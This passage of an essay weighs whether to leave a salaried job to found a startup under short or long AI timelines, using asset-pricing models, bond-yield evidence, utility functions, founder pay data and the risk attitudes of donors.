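An asset-pricing model in *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper largely written by AI agents from Chen's specification, gives an idea of how high m could be. In the model, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it. The household's consumption falls by a quarter, so g is 0.75. The model sets γ at 4, which makes an extra dollar worth 0.75^(−4), or 3.2 times as much as before, even if savings haven't grown. With γ at 1, an extra dollar is worth only 1.3 times as much.

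Chen's model also supports founding a company in particular. The household would like to insure itself by owning AI companies, but founders and early investors hold much of the equity and don't sell it to the public, so publicly traded AI stocks are only a partial substitute. A founder gets the kind of equity an employee can't buy, but it is good insurance only if AI makes the company more valuable.

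The main reply is that governments would probably support people who lost their wages. In the same model, even a very wasteful system of transfers could support people well if output grew enormously. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* deliberately leaves policy out of its baseline forecast. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* is probably the best-known essay on this side, but it isn't personal finance advice. Its author later clarified that "capital" includes factories and data centers, and that the main worry is that societies would have less reason to care about people whose work they no longer needed.

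### Abundance may make extra wealth matter little

*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* recommends taking the family trip to Italy now. If AGI goes well, people will be so much richer in 2040 that the money saved by skipping the trip will improve their lives less than the trip would today, and if it goes badly, they may not be alive to spend the money.

*thoughts on the eve of agi* (bell-boy, 2025), written by a computer science student, summarizes Kokotajlo's argument that savings may matter little after AGI. AI might run a command economy in which money has no use. Or growth might make everyone so rich that people who had saved would have far more money than those who hadn't but be hardly any happier. Kokotajlo concludes that people should try to influence AGI now, while small actions can still have large effects. The student finds the argument sound but doubts that one undergraduate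 could do much to change the outcome.

If someone's other spending rises tenfold, their savings don't grow and γ is 1, then m is 0.1, which is far too low for the venture. But it seems unlikely that everyone would become ten times richer while investments didn't grow. A commenter on *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* points out that $1,000 might become $1 million by 2040, when there could be entirely new and better things to buy. With that return (R = 1,000) and γ at 2, m is 10 if g is 10, but only 0.1 if g is 100.

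So the abundance argument works only if people's other income grows fast enough compared with their investments. If γ is 1, g has to exceed R, and if γ is 2, g only has to exceed the square root of R. A public income that rose with the economy could make this true for most people. The commenter's point about new things to buy suggests a lower γ, since money loses value more slowly when there is always something better to spend it on. But the commenter also thinks it is very unclear whether capital will be worth anything.

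### Savings may become worthless

Savings are worth nothing to someone AI has killed, and little to someone whose property rights a new ruler doesn't recognize. The student thinks the first outcome is more likely than not, though with falling confidence, and also allows for a "singleton", in which one of the first developers of AGI quickly takes power. Neither outcome leaves a reason to accumulate wealth, so m is zero in both. D(short) is −2.1 because the employee had three years of salary to spend.

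A less dramatic loss could have the same effect on the decision. If m would otherwise be 1, a tax that took half of every successful founder's wealth would cut it to 0.5, and the person should then stay in the job whatever their credence. The tax would fall mostly on people who had won the prize, unlike a loss that everyone shared equally.

*Keeping capital is the challenge* accepts that capital will probably matter more after AGI but doubts that ordinary investors could hold on to it. Investing means handing over money for years and trusting what others say about its use, so capital will keep its value only if investors can still get reliable information. Someone who can't tell a real company from one fabricated by AI may lose their savings even though the law still protects them.

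The best reply is that these outcomes aren't certain, and savings could be very valuable if they don't occur. A person who gives a 30% chance to outcomes in which savings are worthless should reduce m by 30%, not set it to zero. In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, Todd (2024) advises building up substantial savings in case wages collapse. A steady job is a reliable way to do that, while the venture offers a small chance of saving far more.

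### A model of the race for wealth

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, asks what would happen if everyone expected capital to replace wages. In this model, households live on wages and capital until transformative AI arrives. AI labor then replaces all human labor at once, and households receive the income from it according to their wealth. If a household has capital k and the average is K, its share of AI labor is proportional to

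(k/K)^λ.

The number λ measures how strongly wealth determines control over AI. At λ = 0, every household gets the same share, so automation doesn't redistribute income. A household with twice the average wealth gets twice the average share at λ = 1, and four times the average share at λ = 2 if everyone else has average wealth. Productivity growth rises from 1.8% to 30% a year.

Each household therefore holds capital both to earn a return and to secure a larger share of AI labor if transformative AI arrives. Bonds don't count towards that share, so nobody will lend unless the interest makes up for the AI labor they could lose. Maresca calculated interest rates using two sets of arrival probabilities, one based on forecasts by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and the other on Metaculus forecasts.

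| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% | 12.88% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

Most of the difference comes from raising λ from 0 to 1. One-year rates are higher with the Metaculus probabilities because more of that probability falls in the next few years. As households accumulate capital, its ordinary return falls, but interest rates stay high because households keep competing to accumulate more.

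The race is a form of prisoner's dilemma. The households in the model are identical, so they all save more and none gets ahead of the others. They save about 80% of output at first, which Maresca admits is extreme. They would all be better off if they could agree to save less, but a household that stopped saving on its own would fall behind.

The model gives another rough estimate of m, also near 3. Capital initially earns 36% of output. At λ = 1, wealth also determines who gets the other 64%, so for a given level of output, each unit of wealth brings in 1/0.36, or about 2.8, times as much. The true m would be lower, because 30% growth doubles incomes in under three years, which makes each extra dollar less valuable.

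However, Maresca assumes that wealth brings control over AI without specifying whether this would happen through markets or politics, and suggests that λ is plausibly 1 or more. Someone who expects governments to share the gains equally is assuming a λ of 0, and nothing in the model shows that they are wrong. Because all households in the model are identical, it also can't show how someone who starts with few savings would fare compared with someone who starts with a fortune.

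### What interest rates can reveal

Interest rates might reflect whether investors expect transformative AI soon. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that the prospect of either very good or very bad outcomes should raise real rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer want to borrow against their future wealth, and people who expect to die see little point in saving. In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues concluded from low real rates on 30- to 50-year loans that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

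Later work makes this harder to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks later. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI sooner. Investors seem to take transformative AI seriously, but yields fell when the simple theory predicts they should rise.

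Andrews and Farboodi show that different beliefs could produce the same fall. In their basic model, investors could have lowered their forecast of consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or an economy without scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. Both extremes affect bond prices in the same way, because a promise of future money is worthless in either. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron doubt that investors expected lower growth. Andrews and Farboodi discuss another possible explanation, that good news about AI improves the government's finances and so makes its debt safer.

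Maresca's second paper reaches the opposite conclusion from the first. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes its main result, that the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. Blockworks describes the difference as a race to save instead of a race to invest. In the second model, workers who depend on their wages and can't invest in risky assets save desperately in safe ones, which pushes the safe rate down. The extra return on shares rises from 6% a year to over 20%.

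A low bond yield is therefore weak evidence against a short world, and a high yield wouldn't show whether savings will be valuable after transformative AI arrives. But the second model suggests that m depends on what a person owns. An extra return of 20% a year compounds to about 2.5 times as much over five years, so savings in shares could be worth much more by then than the same amount in the bank. Shares in one's own startup may do better or worse than either.

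### Averaging over the cases

A person doesn't have to decide which view of wealth is right. Because D(short) rises in proportion to m, they can multiply each case's m by its probability, given a short world, and use the total. For example:

| Case | Probability | m | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces wages | 30% | 3 | 0.90 |
| Abundance | 40% | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Catastrophe or loss of property | 30% | 0 | 0 |
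| Average | | | 0.98 |

D(short) is then 4 × 0.98 − 2.1 = +1.82, and the break-even credence is 31%, close to the base case. Someone who planned only for abundance, because it is the most likely case, would get a D(short) of −1.3 and stay in the job at any credence.

Nearly all of the average comes from the case in which capital replaces wages, so that case's probability needs the most careful estimate. If the person moves 10 points from it to abundance, the average falls to 0.7 and the break-even credence rises to 53%. Moving another five points changes these to 0.56 and 85%. Few people could say with much confidence that the probability of this case is 30% rather than 15%, so a person whose decision depends on the short-world prize has a weaker case for leaving than the original break-even credence of 30% suggested.

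The venture's chance of success may also differ between these cases, since a company that sells to ordinary workers will struggle if they have lost their wages. Suppose the chance is 5% when capital replaces wages and 15% under abundance, so the average in the short world is still 10%. The expected value of the prize then drops from 3.92 to 2.28, and the break-even credence rises to 82%. A company that owns something AI needs, such as computing equipment or a license, might instead be more likely to succeed when capital replaces wages than under abundance.

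Most founders live partly on savings. If a founder spends savings equal to one year's pay and m is 3, those savings would have been worth 3 after arrival instead of 1. That lowers D(short) from +9.9 to +7.9 and raises the break-even credence from 7% to 9%. The change is small because the prize dominates the average, but the nine founders in ten who don't win it would have already spent the savings they needed in an economy without wages.

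## How the comparison changes as the prize grows

A year's pay matters more to a founder who has failed and spent their savings than to one who has just sold a company for millions. The running example has so far counted every year of pay equally. On that assumption, a prize ten times as large adds ten times as much to the venture's expected value, and a big enough prize makes up for almost any chance of failure. But if extra money matters less as a person gets richer, the case for leaving grows much more slowly than the prize, and for some people it soon stops growing.

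### Four ways to value money

A utility function turns the amount of money a person ends up with, w, into a measure of how much it is worth to them, which then replaces money in the expected-value calculation. Four functions cover most of the range:

- Linear utility, u = w. An extra year's pay is always worth the same.
- Logarithmic utility, u = ln w. Every doubling is worth the same, so going from 50 to 100 years' pay adds as much as going from 5 to 10.
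- Utility with a relative risk aversion of 2, u = −1/w. Each doubling is worth half as much as the one before.
- Capped utility, which rises in step with money up to a limit. Beyond that limit, more money adds nothing.

The first three belong to the family u = w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ is relative risk aversion, with u = ln(w) when γ = 1. Hall and Woodward treat γ = 2 as the standard value.

People can roughly estimate their own γ by imagining a coin toss that either doubles everything they will ever have to spend or cuts it by some fraction, and considering the largest cut they would accept. Someone with linear utility would accept any cut short of losing everything. The largest acceptable cut is a half with logarithmic utility, a third when γ is 2, and about a quarter when γ is 3.

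### The chance of success needed to leave

When utility is curved, the result depends on how much the person already has. Suppose they have savings worth two years' pay. In the short world, they then end up with 5 if they keep the job, 42 if the venture succeeds and 3 if it fails. In the long world, the totals are 12, 22 and 10. Leaving is worthwhile if the chance of success is above

q = (u(J) − u(F)) / (u(V) − u(F)).

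This is the earlier formula with utilities in place of years' pay, and J, V and F now include savings. For logarithmic utility in the short world, it gives

q = (ln 5 − ln 3) / (ln 42 − ln 3) = 0.51 / 2.64 = 19.4%.

For a risk aversion of 2, it gives

q = (1/3 − 1/5) / (1/3 − 1/42) = 43.1%.

The table shows the chance of success needed in each world, with the original prizes (40 and 20) and with prizes ten times as large. The capped utility stops rising at 22, a successful founder's total in the long world. Money saved until after AI arrives counts at face value, so m is 1.

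| Utility | Short world | Short world, prize × 10 | Long world | Long world, prize × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5.1% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 1.0% |
| Capped at 22 | 10.5% | 10.5% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Logarithmic | 19.4% | 10.4% | 23.1% | 6.1% |
| Risk aversion of 2 | 43.1% | 40.3% | 30.6% | 17.5% |

In the base case, the venture has a 10% chance of success, and someone with linear utility breaks even at a 30% credence in a short world. Someone with any of the other three utility functions should keep the job whatever they believe about AI. At a 20% chance of success, someone with linear utility should leave at any credence, while someone with logarithmic utility should leave only if their credence is above 59%.

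A certainty equivalent is the sure amount a person would accept in place of a gamble, and it expresses the difference in years' pay. In the short world of the base case, a founder ends up with an average of 6.9 years' pay, including savings. Someone with logarithmic utility would accept a sure 3.9 instead, and someone with a risk aversion of 2 would accept 3.3, which is barely more than a failed founder has. Both amounts are less than the 5 they would have if they kept the job.

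Making the prize ten times as large cuts the chance needed in the short world by a factor of ten for linear utility and by slightly less than two for logarithmic utility. With a risk aversion of 2, it hardly changes anything. The utility −1/w can never rise above zero, however rich the person becomes, so even an infinite prize leaves

q = (1/3 − 1/5) / (1/3) = 40%.

Logarithmic utility has no such ceiling, but the prize has to be enormous to justify leaving. For a founder with a 10% chance of success in the short world, the total after success has to be at least 3 × (5/3)^10, or 496 years' pay, compared with 42 in the example. With a 5% chance, the total has to be about 82,000 years' pay. Someone with this kind of utility therefore learns much less about what to do than they might expect from hearing that AI could make successful founders ten times richer.

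### Why short timelines can become a reason to stay

With linear utility and the original prizes, the venture needs a lower chance of success in the short world than in the long one, but with a risk aversion of 2 it needs a higher chance. A person this cautious who comes to believe that transformative AI will arrive soon should become less willing to leave their job, even though the short-world prize is twice as large.

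The reason is that less future pay remains in the short world to cushion a failure. Failure costs two years' pay in both worlds, but it cuts the person's total by 40% in the short world (from 5 years' pay to 3) and by 17% in the long world (from 12 to 10). At a risk aversion of 2, failure reduces utility eight times as much in the short world as in the long one, while the utility gap between success and failure is only 5.7 times as large. With logarithmic utility, failure reduces utility 2.8 times as much and the gap is 3.3 times as large, so the short world still favors leaving.

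In this example, the break-even credence becomes an upper limit when risk aversion is above about 1.25. With a risk aversion of 2 and a 35% chance of success, the person should leave only if their credence in a short world is below 9%. Larger prizes can produce the same reversal at lower risk aversion. When both prizes are ten times as large, someone with logarithmic utility and a 10% chance of success should leave unless their credence in a short world is above 85%.

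Savings can undo the reversal. At a risk aversion of 2, the chance of success needed to justify leaving is about the same in both worlds when the person has between five and six years' pay saved. With 20 years' pay saved, it is 13% in the short world and 22% in the long world, so short timelines are again a reason to leave. Two people with the same idea, forecast and attitude to risk can draw opposite conclusions from news about AI because one has much more saved.

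A public income would help in the same way. It doesn't affect the choice if utility is linear, but if utility is curved, it makes failure less harmful. If everyone received five years' pay in the short world, the chance of success needed at a risk aversion of 2 would fall from 43% to 24%. Predictions about government support after transformative AI therefore matter a lot to a cautious person with few savings, even if founders and employees would receive the same amount.

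All these figures assume the money has to last equally long in both worlds. Someone who thinks AI will soon bring either abundance or extinction may need only enough to live on until then. For them, ending up with three years' pay in the short world isn't such a hardship, so the reversal may not apply.

### What founders' payoffs are worth after allowing for risk

Real payoffs to founders shrink in much the same way. In a 2007 working paper, Hall and Woodward estimated how much a person would pay for the shares of a randomly chosen venture-funded founding team. 80,000 Hours reproduces the results, in millions of 2006 dollars.

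| Relative risk aversion | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|
| 0 | $9.2 million |
| 1 | $2.0 million |
| 2 | $0.9 million |
| 3 | $0.6 million |

Switching from linear to logarithmic utility removes more than three-quarters of the value, because much of the average comes from a few enormous payoffs that would go to people who were already rich.

The 2008 paper values one founder's opportunity instead of a team's shares, and subtracts what the founder could have earned elsewhere. For someone with $1 million in savings and a $300,000 job, the opportunity is worth $4.4 million with linear utility, $1.2 million at a risk aversion of 0.9 and only $0.2 million at a risk aversion of 2. If the job pays $600,000, the value at a risk aversion of 2 falls to negative $1.7 million. The version published in 2010 has a higher average payoff, but Hall and Woodward still found a certainty equivalent only slightly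 above zero at a risk aversion of 2.

They also calculated what a founder would pay today for a small extra claim on the company's success. A claim with an expected payoff of one dollar next year would be worth between 9 and 22 cents. Only about five cents of the discount comes from waiting a year. The rest comes from the claim paying almost entirely in cases where the founder already has plenty of money. But for founders with little saved, an extra dollar of savings is worth more than three dollars, since it reduces the damage if the company pays nothing.

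In principle, founders could give investors some of their gains in the best outcomes in return for more money in the worst ones. Investors own shares in many companies, so they could bear the risk more easily. But venture capitalists generally refuse to do this at an early stage, because founders might then work less hard and people with poor ideas might apply. So even if a venture has a high expected value, its founder can't count on investors to make the risk tolerable.

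### Faster pay for funded founders

Hall and Woodward assumed that founders earn a flat $150,000 a year until they sell the company or it closes. Ewens, Nanda and Stanton replied in *Founder-CEO Compensation and Non-Diversifiable Risk* (2019) that founders don't have to wait that long for decent pay. They used surveys of 933 venture-backed technology companies in 2015 and 1,552 in 2017. Within three years of starting a company, 80% of founder-CEOs had either left or reached the product and revenue milestones at which their pay rises sharply.

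In a later version, *Founder-CEO Compensation and Selection into Venture Capital-Backed Entrepreneurship* (Ewens, Nanda and Stanton, 2020), founder-CEOs earned an average of $85,000 before the company had a product and $165,000 once it had one, even if it had no revenue yet. The surveys don't follow companies over time, so part of this difference could arise because the companies that survive had always paid well. When the economists compared companies that had a product with only the better-paying companies that didn't, pay was still 42% higher at the companies with a product.

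The 2019 paper repeated Hall and Woodward's calculation with newer data on company sales, first with flat pay and then with pay that rises as the company ages. The table gives certainty equivalents in millions of dollars.

| Pay in other job | Savings | Linear, flat pay | Linear, rising pay | Risk aversion of 2, flat pay | Risk aversion of 2, rising pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $0.1 million | 7.1 | 7.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
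| $300,000 | $1 million | 7.1 | 7.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| $450,000 | $1 million | 6.6 | 6.8 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| $600,000 | $1 million | 6.1 | 6.3 | −1.0 | −0.4 |

Rising pay is worth only $0.2 million to a person with linear utility, but up to $0.6 million to the risk-averse people in the table, because the money arrives before they know whether the company will make them rich. That is enough to turn a small loss into a small gain for many founders, but it doesn't restore most of the prize's value. For someone with $1 million and a $300,000 job, a venture worth $7.3 million on average is still worth only $0.8 million after allowing for risk.

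The 2019 paper concluded that fewer than 1% of all workers would be worse off founding a company of this kind. In the later version, risk could deter about 15% of people who earn over $225,000. The two results are compatible because that group is only the top 2% of earners, though a senior software engineer may well belong to it. Someone with a $400,000 salary needs about $660,000 in savings to make founding worthwhile if pay rises after the first product, or $1.25 million if pay is flat. With a $600,000 salary, the figures are $3.1 million and $4.8 million.

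Founders' backgrounds fit this account. In *The Evolution of CEO Compensation in Venture Capital Backed Startups* (Ewens, Nanda and Stanton, 2020), founder-CEOs are 36 years old on average and have nearly 12 years of experience, and their last job before founding was usually mid-level. People in the best-paid positions rarely leave to found companies.

Evidence also suggests that getting to a product sooner changes who leaves a job to start a company. Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, so software startups no longer had to buy expensive equipment. In the industries that benefited, the share of three-year-old companies without a product fell from 35.2% to 29.9%. The number of founders who had previously earned more than $225,000 rose by over 70% in those industries and hardly changed in others. AI coding tools might have a similar effect, although they also help competitors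 reach a product sooner.

In the running example, halving the cost of failure lowers the required chance of success more than a tenfold increase in the prize does. Suppose a founder earns enough along the way that failure costs one year's pay instead of two. At a risk aversion of 2, the chance of success needed in the short world falls from 43% to 22%, whereas the tenfold prize lowers it only to 40%. Even with logarithmic utility, halving the cost of failure lowers it to 9.5%, slightly further than the tenfold prize does.

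This help reaches only founders who have already raised money. Joining someone else's startup may not be a good alternative. The same economists found that senior employees who aren't founders receive less pay and fewer shares than founders, so very few people with high salaries would find joining worthwhile for the money alone.

### Why donors may value money almost linearly

The value of an extra dollar falls more slowly as donations grow than as personal spending grows. In the 80,000 Hours post, Shulman uses this to suggest a plan for Sam, the engineer tempted to start a company. Sam could stop giving $10,000 from a salary and instead plan to give away half of any startup proceeds above $10 million. After allowing for risk, Sam's own living standard could stay the same, while the expected benefit to others would be much larger.

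Suppose now that a person with logarithmic utility in the running example keeps the first 22 years' pay and gives away the rest. They value each year's pay they donate as much as the last one they kept, however much they give. The table shows the chance of success they would need in the short world.

| Short-world prize | Keeps everything | Gives away everything above 22 | Linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|
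| 40 | 19.4% | 17.6% | 5.1% |
| 400 | 10.4% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| 4,000 | 7.1% | 0.3% | 0.05% |

With the original prize, donating makes little difference because the founder keeps most of the money. When the prize is 100 times as large, almost all of it goes to charity, and the chance of success needed to justify leaving the job falls nearly in proportion to further increases in the prize. A donor is therefore cautious about losing money they need but almost indifferent to risk above that level. Someone who plans to donate should check how much of the prize they would actually give away before assuming that its value to them is proportional to its size.

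Each extra dollar donated can do almost as much good as the one before, because one donor usually provides a tiny share of a cause's money. Christiano (2013), in *Risk aversion and investment (for altruists)*, calls this a "knee-jerk" case for ignoring risk, in which twice as much money does twice as much good. He makes an exception for unusual donors whose causes few others would support.

Tomasik illustrates that exception with a new charity that has only a few funders. Its first employees may be much better than anyone it could hire later, and its most important research may come first. It also needs enough money to get started. A sure $200,000 could therefore do more good than a 10% chance of $3 million, although the gamble is worth $300,000 on average. A large charity that could spend either sum on more of the same work would do better with the gamble.

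### Giving more from a safe job

People tend to give a larger share of their income when they become rich, which can make risky careers look better for charity than they are. Suppose someone can take a job that pays a certain $100,000, or found a company that has a 10% chance of paying them $600,000 and otherwise pays them $50,000. They would give away half of the $600,000, but only 10% of either smaller income. The expected donation is $34,500 from the company and $10,000 from the job.

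But the employee could also give $34,500 and live on the remaining $65,500. The founder would live on $45,000 nine times out of ten and on $300,000 otherwise, which with logarithmic utility is equivalent to a sure income of about $54,000. The charity receives the same amount on average in both cases, and the employee lives better. Starting the company seemed to do more for charity only because the employee's giving was capped at 10% and the founder's was not.

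This objection fails when the prize is large enough. If success paid $2 million, a founder who kept $300,000 would give $1.7 million, and the expected donation would be $174,500, more than the employee's entire salary. Some people would also happily give away most of a fortune but never a third of an ordinary salary. For them, the risky career may raise more money even at lower prizes, though a commitment to give away part of the proceeds would be more convincing than an intention to do so.

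The same test, applied to the running example, compares the total money available. In the short world, the venture brings in 4.9 years' pay on average and the job brings in 3, so a donor who doesn't need the money has a reason to leave. In the long world, the venture averages 9.2 and the job brings in 10. Being willing to take risks doesn't make up for a lower average, so a donor who is confident of a long world should keep the job and give more of the salary.

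### When donors take the same bet

Even if each donor provides only a small part of a cause's funding, the donors' gambles may succeed or fail together. Imagine 100 donors who can each give 1 unit for certain or take a 10% chance of giving 12. The good the cause does rises with the square root of its total funding, so four times as much money does twice as much good.

If all 100 give for certain, the cause receives 100 units and does 10 units of good. If they gamble independently, about ten win in a typical year, and the expected good is 10.8. The gambles are worthwhile because the wins and losses largely cancel out. If one event decides all the gambles, the cause receives 1,200 units one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The expected good is only 3.5, although the expected funding is the same as with independent gambles.

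Christiano raises this problem for investments in the stock market, where all investors gain and lose together. Risks that other donors don't share are more attractive. *Against much financial risk tolerance* similarly concludes that small donors should be more inclined towards investments such as startups, whose returns depend heavily on the individual company. A reader disputed even this advice.

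An AI startup's success may be more correlated with other startups' success than is usual. If it succeeds because demand for AI soars, many other AI founders and investors will also become rich, and some may support the same causes. Suppose that a cause's other funding triples whenever the founder succeeds. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total funding, the founder's donation does a third as much good as it would have if funding had stayed the same. The gamble is therefore worth more if the founder plans to donate to a neglected cause that other AI founders are unlikely to support.

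### Tiny chances of vast prizes

If value is linear, a large enough prize can justify any chance of success above zero. In the short world, a venture with a one-in-a-million chance beats the job if the prize is more than about two million years' pay. At a salary of $300,000, that is $600 billion, so for money, the size of the economy soon limits this argument. The value of preventing human extinction, or of other good that a person might hope to do, has no obvious limit of this kind. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always prefers a tiny chance of a sufficiently good outcome to a certain but more modest one.

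The St Petersburg paradox, which Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713, takes the same reasoning to its limit. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The game pays $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected value:

1/2 × $2 + 1/4 × $4 + 1/8 × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The game's expected payoff is infinite, so a person with linear utility should give up everything they own to play once, even though the game pays more than $16 only one time in 16.

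A series of double-or-nothing bets is more like a career. If each bet has a 51% chance of doubling everything a person has and a 49% chance of losing it all, it raises the expected value by 2%, so someone with linear utility should always bet again. After ten bets, the expected value is 22% higher, but the person has only a 0.12% chance of having anything left. *Risk neutrality in EA* (2022), a blog post, links the St Petersburg paradox to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The post says that he explicitly endorsed this sort of bet, and it rejects that view.

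Payoffs to startup founders follow a milder version of the same pattern. In the data on funded companies, payoffs above $1 billion were about 13 times rarer than payoffs above $100 million, so the probability falls only a little faster than the payoff rises. A small error in estimating how rare the largest payoffs are can therefore change the decision for someone with linear utility, but it hardly matters for someone with logarithmic utility.

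Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, proposed logarithmic utility as a solution in 1738. It makes the coin game worth a sure $4 to someone with no other money. But it works only because the prizes grow slowly enough. If the logarithm of the prize doubled with every toss, the expected utility would again be infinite. Avoiding fanaticism altogether requires a different change.

### Putting a limit on utility

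One option is a utility function with an upper limit, such as u = w / (w + 100), which is close to linear for small amounts and never reaches 1. With this function, the chance of success needed in the short world is 6.9%, not far above the 5.1% needed with linear utility. If the prize is ten times as large, the required chance falls to 2.4%, but no prize can bring it below 1.9%, so a one-in-a-million venture is never worthwhile.

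The drawback is that even very large differences hardly count near the limit. Someone with this utility function would prefer a certain 10,000 units to a 99% chance of a million. That may be reasonable if the units are years of pay, since it is hard to imagine what anyone would do with the extra money. But if the units are lives saved, the person would choose to save 10,000 people rather than accept a 1% risk of failure in order to save a million. A limit high enough to avoid this result would also let smaller chances of success justify leaving the job.

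### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another option is to treat any probability below some cutoff as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this, and the naturalist Buffon later proposed a cutoff of 1 in 10,000. Such a cutoff leaves ordinary decisions unchanged, including the running example with its 10% chance of success. People already do something similar when they don't plan for being struck by a meteorite.

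Any particular cutoff is hard to justify, however, and the choice can matter for startups. A founder with a 30% chance of getting funding has roughly a 1 in 1,850 chance of a payoff above $1 billion, which a cutoff of 1 in 1,000 would exclude but Buffon's would not. If each payoff is valued at the bottom of its range, those above $1 billion provide 22% of the average. The result also depends on how the founder groups the outcomes. If they count every payoff above $100 million as one outcome, its probability is about 1 in 150, so the billion-dollar payoffs stay in the calculation.

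Small chances can also add up across people, so a rule of ignoring them can be very bad for a group even when it looks sensible for one person. Suppose 1,000 researchers each have an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a disaster. With a cutoff of 1 in 1,000, each of them should ignore the chance and do something else, although together they would have a 39% chance of preventing the disaster.

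### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Expected utility explains caution entirely by how much each outcome is worth. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* discusses a different view, in which people may reasonably care about the risk itself. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a rule of this kind in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). For a venture with two possible outcomes, its value is

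u(F) + r(q) × (u(V) − u(F)).

The person starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds a share of the possible improvement. In ordinary expected utility, that share is the chance of success, q. A cautious person uses a smaller share, such as r(q) = q², so a 10% chance of success counts as 1%.

With linear utility, this r raises the required chance of success from 5.1% to 22.6% in the short world and from 16.7% to 40.8% in the long one. If the prize is ten times larger, the required chances under this r fall to 7.1% and 10.2%. Unlike someone with a risk aversion of 2, a person with this r still responds strongly to larger prizes, and short timelines still make leaving more attractive. Two people who both call themselves cautious may therefore need different advice if one gets less value from each extra dollar and the other dislikes the risk of failure.

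The rule reduces the influence of tiny probabilities but doesn't eliminate it. With r(q) = q², the St Petersburg game is worth $3, but if the prizes quadruple with each toss instead of doubling, its value is infinite again. A person who wants to rule out fanaticism would still need to limit utility.

Buchak's rule can also violate the sure-thing principle, which is that a person should choose an option if they would choose it in both worlds. Suppose that the chance of success is 22.6% and the credence in a short world is 90%. If the person applies the rule to each world separately, the job scores higher in both the short world (3 to 2.99) and the long world (10 to 8.61). But if they apply it to all the possible outcomes together, the venture scores higher (3.08 to 3.07). They would therefore resign today, even though they know they will wish they had stayed once they learn which world they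 are in. Defenders of the rule can reply that the spread of outcomes across both worlds is part of what the person is choosing. Someone unconvinced by that reply has a good reason to keep to expected utility and express their caution through the shape of the utility function.

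## When the payoff is good done for others

Someone who wants to do good for others can value gains almost in proportion to their size. But the same donation or year of work may do far more good, or far less, if transformative AI arrives in 2028 rather than 2040. Leverage is how much good a given effort does in one timeline scenario compared with another.

### Probability times leverage

In an altruistic decision, the weight of each scenario is its probability multiplied by its leverage. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the person in the running example donates everything they earn, and that a donation does L times as much good in the short world as in the long one. The break-even credence becomes

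p* = −D(long) / (L × D(short) − D(long)) = 0.8 / (1.9L + 0.8).

This is the familiar 30% when L is 1, 12% when L is 3, and 56% when L is one third.

Someone with a 20% credence in a short world and an L of 3 gives the two worlds weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The short world has 43% of the total weight, which is above 30%, so they should leave. They should use the 43% only to compare ways to do good. Their credence is still 20%, and they should use that for other decisions, such as whether to take out a mortgage. If a venture does less good than the job in both worlds, no amount of leverage makes it the better choice.

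In *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, the student who compared sprinting with investing favored the world with the most leverage. But probability matters too, so a world with ten times the leverage deserves less weight if it is 20 times less likely.

*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* asks people to write down their credences for AGI arriving in 2027, 2032 and 2042, the plan they would follow if they were certain of each date, and how much each plan would reduce the risk of disaster. They then multiply each plan's effect by the credence in its date and choose the plan with the highest result. The exercise is useful for people who drop everything when they hear that timelines are short, although they may not yet have the skills to help if AGI arrives soon.

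But this method counts each plan's benefits only in the scenario it was made for. Suppose someone has credences of 30%, 40% and 30% in the three dates, and scores their plans like this:

| Plan | AGI in 2027 | AGI in 2032 | AGI in 2042 | Score for its own date | Score for all dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start research now | 10 | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Train for two years | 1 | 7 | 6 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
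| Do a PhD | 0 | 2 | 12 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

The PhD ranks first if each plan gets credit only for the date it is meant for, but last when all the dates count. The post suggests that people who are risk-averse about their impact blend plans. But ordinary expected value already gives credit to a plan that does some good in every scenario, so even someone who doesn't mind risk should add up each plan's value across all the dates.

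### Whether short worlds offer more leverage

Greenblatt gives several reasons why effort achieves more if timelines are short. Fewer people are working on the problem now than would be in ten years. Less will have changed by the time AI becomes dangerous, so researchers can aim their work at the companies and methods that exist today. He also finds it easier to think concretely about the near future. Finally, he believes that short timelines are riskier and that effort usually achieves more when the risk is higher.

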